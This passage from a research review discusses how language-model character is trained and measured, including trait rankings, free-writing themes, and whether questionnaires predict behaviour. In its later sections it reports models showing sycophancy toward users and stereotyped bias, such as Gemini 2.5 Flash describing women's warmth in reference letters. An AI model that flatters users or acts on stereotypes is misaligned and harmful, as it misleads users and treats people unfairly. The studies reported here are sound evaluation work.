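The "put first" wording also gave the most consistent answers about numbers. Blumer and colleagues measured consistency by finding the single ranking that best fits a model's choices and counting the choices that contradict it. With "put first", only 0.2% of choices contradicted the ranking, compared with a third when the model was asked which number it would "personally fancy". A researcher who picked the most repeatable wording would therefore have measured how well a model sorts numbers and learned very little about its preferences.

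### How character training works

Testing the fifth step requires models whose character has been changed on purpose. Companies publish little about how they do this, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released a complete method and the resulting models in *Open Character Training*. They gave each of three small chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones.

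They first wrote a constitution for each character, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous character's includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

The next stage was distillation. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character. The smaller model being trained answered the same prompts without the constitution. Preference optimisation then trained it to favour the larger model's answers over its own.

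In the last stage, introspection, the partly trained model wrote about itself. It produced 10,000 replies to ten requests, including one for a long Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on this text was meant to fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out. The fine-tuning might also strengthen incidental habits, since a model can pass on preferences through text that never mentions them, but nobody seems to have checked whether it does.

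Maiya and colleagues measured the result from the models' behavior rather than their self-descriptions. In each trial, they named two traits, such as *pedantic* and *supportive*, and told the model to adopt whichever it preferred without revealing its choice. The model then answered an ordinary user request, and GLM 4.5 Air judged from the reply which trait it had adopted. After 25,000 trials with about 150 traits, they gave each trait an Elo score, the rating used in chess. In standard Elo, a trait rated 200 points above another should be chosen over it about 76% of the time.

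Before training, the three models' rankings of the traits correlated at .44 on average, and Gemma ranked *anxious* first. After training with the loving constitution, the average was .87, so the models now ranked much the same traits highly. They also ranked opposite traits such as arrogance lower, although the constitutions describe only what the character should be like.

The new characters were fairly hard to disrupt. In one test, the original model answered a request in its usual style, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". A classifier predicted from this second reply which of the 11 characters the model had. Its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was .95 for Llama, .86 for Qwen and .95 for Gemma. Without the introspection stage, the scores were .79, .66 and .84.

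The trait test has two weaknesses. GLM was both teacher and judge, so it may have been especially good at recognising its own idea of a loving reply. And if a model ignored the instruction to adopt a trait, the judge would still have to name one, presumably the one closer to the model's usual style. The scores therefore reflect both the model's choices and its usual style. That matters less if the aim is to find lasting tendencies, because a model's usual style is one of them.

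### Which traits leading models share

In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) ran the trait test on nine models current in early 2026, often the cheaper versions in their families. They used 144 traits and 10,256 trials per model, again with GLM 4.5 Air as the judge.

The models' trait rankings were already about as similar as one might expect from a shared training programme. The correlation averaged .763 across the 36 pairs of models, ranging from .636 between Qwen3 and Trinity-Mini to .906 between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. All nine models tended to be systematic, methodical and analytical, and each ranked *foolish* and *sycophantic* among its bottom 15 traits.

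The models' rankings differed most for traits in the middle. The standard deviation of a trait's rank across models was about 9 places at the top, 16 at the bottom and 23 in between. For *poetic* it was 37, not far below the roughly 42 expected if its ranks were random. *Contemplative*, *simplistic* and *playful* also varied widely. Krishna and colleagues suggest that these middling traits, mostly matters of style, give a model its own personality.

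Some of that pattern may come from ranking noisy scores. Each trait appeared in only about 142 of a model's trials, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about four percentage points. Traits in the middle have similar scores, so a small error can move one past many others, while a trait far ahead of the rest stays near the top. Testing each model twice would show how much of the disagreement is noise. Noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement about *poetic*, though, because its rank varies much more than its neighbours' ranks do.

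Krishna and colleagues also tested the older GPT-4o. *Poetic* fell from 29th in GPT-4o's trait ranking to 124th in GPT-5.1's, while *patient* rose from 79th to 17th. The two OpenAI models' rankings correlated at .831, so GPT-5.1's ranking was closer to a Claude model's than to GPT-4o's. The researchers think it highly likely that both OpenAI models were built on the same base model. If so, later training must have caused the difference.

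Newer GPT models also gave more conventional one-word answers in Parikh's census. A model that stops being poetic might well stop giving unusual words, so the two trends may be linked. The evidence for this is weak, though, because both trends come from one company's models and many other things changed between these releases.

### Themes and manner in free writing

An invitation to write about anything is the closest essay-length equivalent of free association. For *Convergent Form, Divergent Voice*, Tenner and Tenner (2026) gave 26 models from six companies such an invitation 25 times each in April 2026. They also asked what the models cared about, what they wanted, and how they would change the world, adding "Not as an assistant" or similar wording in some versions. The paper and all 3,770 replies are in their GitHub repository, with an archived copy on Zenodo. One author, Lume Tenner,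 is an instance of Claude Opus 4.6, which is also one of the 26 models.

Eighteen of the models wrote much the same kind of essay, a lyrical reflection on paying attention to small things, often set in late afternoon light. Language models then labelled every reply in both parts of the study with themes from a list of 24.

Tenner and Tenner compared the themes using cosine similarity, which is 0 if two sets of replies have no themes in common and 1 if they have the same themes in the same proportions. The average similarity between a model's free writing and its answers to each of the three questions was 0.08 to 0.17. For example, Kimi models often used Japanese aesthetic terms in their essays, but none of those terms appeared in their answers about values. Answers about caring and wanting were similar to each other (0.82), but neither had much in common with answers about changing the world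 (0.23 and 0.20).

So the subjects a model freely chooses to write about are a poor guide to the values it states, which isn't very surprising because the prompts invite different subjects. A person who writes an essay about an old teapot might still answer that they would end poverty, and so might everyone else who was asked. A more useful comparison would first subtract the average themes for each prompt across models, as Mischel and Shoda did for each situation at the summer camp. If the models that wrote about teapots more than average also mentioned poverty more than average, the essays would help predict the answers even though the two share no themes.

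Tenner and Tenner argue that a model's manner persists even though its themes change. They say that Claude models hedge about their inner lives and that Gemini describes itself in terms of architecture. When they asked GPT-5.4 what it cared about, it denied having feelings or wants and then listed values anyway. It did this in all ten replies to the plain question and in 26 of 30 replies when the question began "Not as an assistant".

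The evidence for persistence is less systematic than the evidence on themes. GPT-5.4's two sets of replies are to versions of the same question. Some manners also varied with the question. Gemini used architectural language only in answers about caring and wanting, and Grok 4.2's blunt refusal to hedge disappeared when the question was about changing the world. A fairer test would train a classifier on the essays and check whether it could identify which model wrote each answer about values.

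The essay results also conflict with the finding that GPT models have become less poetic. In the trait test, GPT-5.1 was much less poetic than GPT-4o. But on a count of typical features of the lyrical essay, OpenAI's models up to GPT-4o scored between 3 and 8, GPT-4.1 scored 80, and GPT-5.4 scored 124. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 are different models, which could explain the conflict. It's also possible that recent GPT models write plainly when someone wants help and lyrically when nobody asks for anything in particular, in which case neither test alone would describe the disposition correctly.

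### Do models act as they describe themselves?

The fourth step is about predicting behavior, and most of the evidence on that comes from questionnaires. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models questionnaires on self-control and the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They then tested the models on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks).

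Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable made its agreeableness score much higher but barely changed its sycophancy.

In the same experiments, chat models varied about 40% less in their Big Five answers than the base models they were made from. Post-training had made the answers more repeatable, which is the first step of the argument, but had not made them good predictors.

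*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in related tasks. The models wrote reference letters, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. Across the models, questionnaire scores correlated with one another much as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of .47). But the scores were at best weakly related to what the models did, and for sexism and racism the relation was negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but filled letters for women with words about their warmth.

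With so few models, a correlation must reach about .5 to be statistically significant, so the negative correlations may be due to chance. There's still no sign that the questionnaires work. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women may set off a model's trained caution, while a request for a reference letter does not.

This is the best argument for trying free associations instead, because the cue *nurse* doesn't look like a question about sexism. Abramski and colleagues found gender stereotypes of different strengths in three models' word associations. An obvious next step, which nobody appears to have taken, is to test whether models with more stereotyped associations also write more stereotyped letters.

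### When the questions did predict behaviour

Broad traits predict particular acts rather poorly in people too, so the problem may be partly the questionnaire. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tried narrower questions on 11 models in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. For instance, before a card game in which players decide how many cards to risk turning over, the researchers had the model rate its intention to turn cards over carefully *in this game*.

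They tested each model under 54 combinations of settings and prompts and calculated whether its answers and its behaviour rose and fell together. The last column below shows how well a model's behaviour matched across the two kinds of session under the same settings.

| Behaviour | Correlation with answers in the same conversation | Correlation with answers in a separate conversation | Correlation of behaviour between the two |
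|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

In the same conversation, the narrow questions predicted task results about as well as similar questions do with people, except for bias. The Big Five predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most .07 for the first three tasks.

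Part of this success came from having the questions in the conversation, because models that had just rated a way of behaving tended to adopt it. In a separate conversation, where the models could no longer see their answers, those answers no longer predicted sycophancy. No questionnaire could have predicted it, because the models' sycophancy wasn't consistent between the two kinds of session. Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation when the conversations were separate. Giving the models detailed personas made their answers more consistent but did not restore the correlation in the other nine.

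Bias is the odd case, because a model's behaviour hardly changed but its answers predicted that behaviour in reverse. The firmer its stated commitment to avoiding stereotypes, the more stereotyped its associations were. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. An auditor could still use such a score if they knew the relationship was reversed.

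These correlations describe changes *within* one model as its settings vary. They don't show that a model that scores higher than others also behaves differently from them, which the fourth step requires. Scenarios are a more direct way to compare models. Liu and colleagues found that models' questionnaire scores differed from their choices in matching scenarios by an average of 22.7 percentage points. The gap was widest for acting rashly when upset, which models reported doing more often than they chose it in the scenarios.

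For free association, the equivalent study would compare many models' associations with their behaviour. Detecting a correlation of .5 with the usual 80% chance of success takes about 29 unrelated models, and a correlation of .3 takes about 85. Parikh's census had 105, but many of them are related. Age would also be a problem, because newer models may both give more conventional words and behave more cautiously. The two would then correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated.

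### Changing the character on purpose

Training one model in two ways and comparing the results avoids that problem. No one appears to have published a study that gives a model a free association test before and after character training. Two experiments from autumn 2026 come close in different ways.

In the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, a person's immediate reaction to something like a late bus comes from a deeper belief about themselves, such as that they are incapable or unlovable. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open models on a few hundred such reactions, all written from one of six beliefs (three negative ones and their opposites). The reactions hardly ever named the belief.

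They then measured which belief a model favoured in other kinds of situations, such as explaining events or remembering things. Each question had six possible replies, one per belief, and the model's choice was the reply it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. Before training, models chose the target belief 16.7% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. Training raised this by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

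The trained belief received 46% to 52% of the choices with its own tone, so a general turn towards gloom or cheerfulness doesn't fully explain the result. General gloom would have raised the three negative beliefs equally, giving each a third of the negative choices. The one exception was training on *unlovable*, which raised *worthless* even more. Models trained on neutral replies to the same events didn't show the shift.

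The training also changed the models' behavior. When asked factual questions they could answer correctly, models trained to react as if incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief.

This gives some support to the idea that small reactions and broader conduct are linked. But Wu and colleagues introduced the reactions and observed the change in conduct, whereas with a free association test we would have to infer a model's broader conduct from the reactions it already has. A despairing thought about a bus is also much closer to a belief about oneself than an answer like *mango* is.

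Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, went from character to conduct. They wrote constitutions describing a model that is risk-averse about money and other resources, and trained four models to respond as a copy of the same model would with the constitution in front of it. The target was an exact degree of caution, in which an amount x is worth u(x) = −e^(−0.01x). For such an agent, a coin toss for $100 is worth as much as a certain

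−100 ln(0.5e⁻¹ + 0.5) ≈ $38,

so it should prefer a certain $40 to the coin toss. It should still take a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5.

The training prompts were open-ended situations without the main test's numbered options and explicit probabilities. The trained models still became more cautious on that test, the two Gemma models much more so than the two Qwen models. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format again, for example by replacing the probabilities with words like "likely" or having the model act through a software tool. The best of the trained Qwen versions made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original questions. Direct training worked at least as well for the Gemma models.

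The Qwen figures come from the best of 12 constitutions, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down good bets close to the point where it should have been indifferent. All four models came to favor immediate rewards more strongly, which nobody had intended. Still, a trained trait can survive a change of format, as the third step requires, though how well depends on the model.

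No one has yet measured associations in models like these. The 33 trained models that Maiya and colleagues released would be a good place to start, because the same 11 characters exist in three model families. A researcher could give all of them the same few hundred cues, in several wordings, and subtract each original model's answers from those of its trained versions. The researcher could then train a classifier to recognise the characters from the associations of the Llama and Qwen versions and test it on the Gemma versions, where guessing would be right one time in 11.

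Success with the sarcastic or poetic character would not mean much, since a poetic model may choose ornate words for any cue. The loving character and the one devoted to human flourishing would be a better test, because they have similar manners but somewhat different priorities. The experiment would also need versions of the model trained on neutral text, since any extra training might change its answer from one fruit to another.
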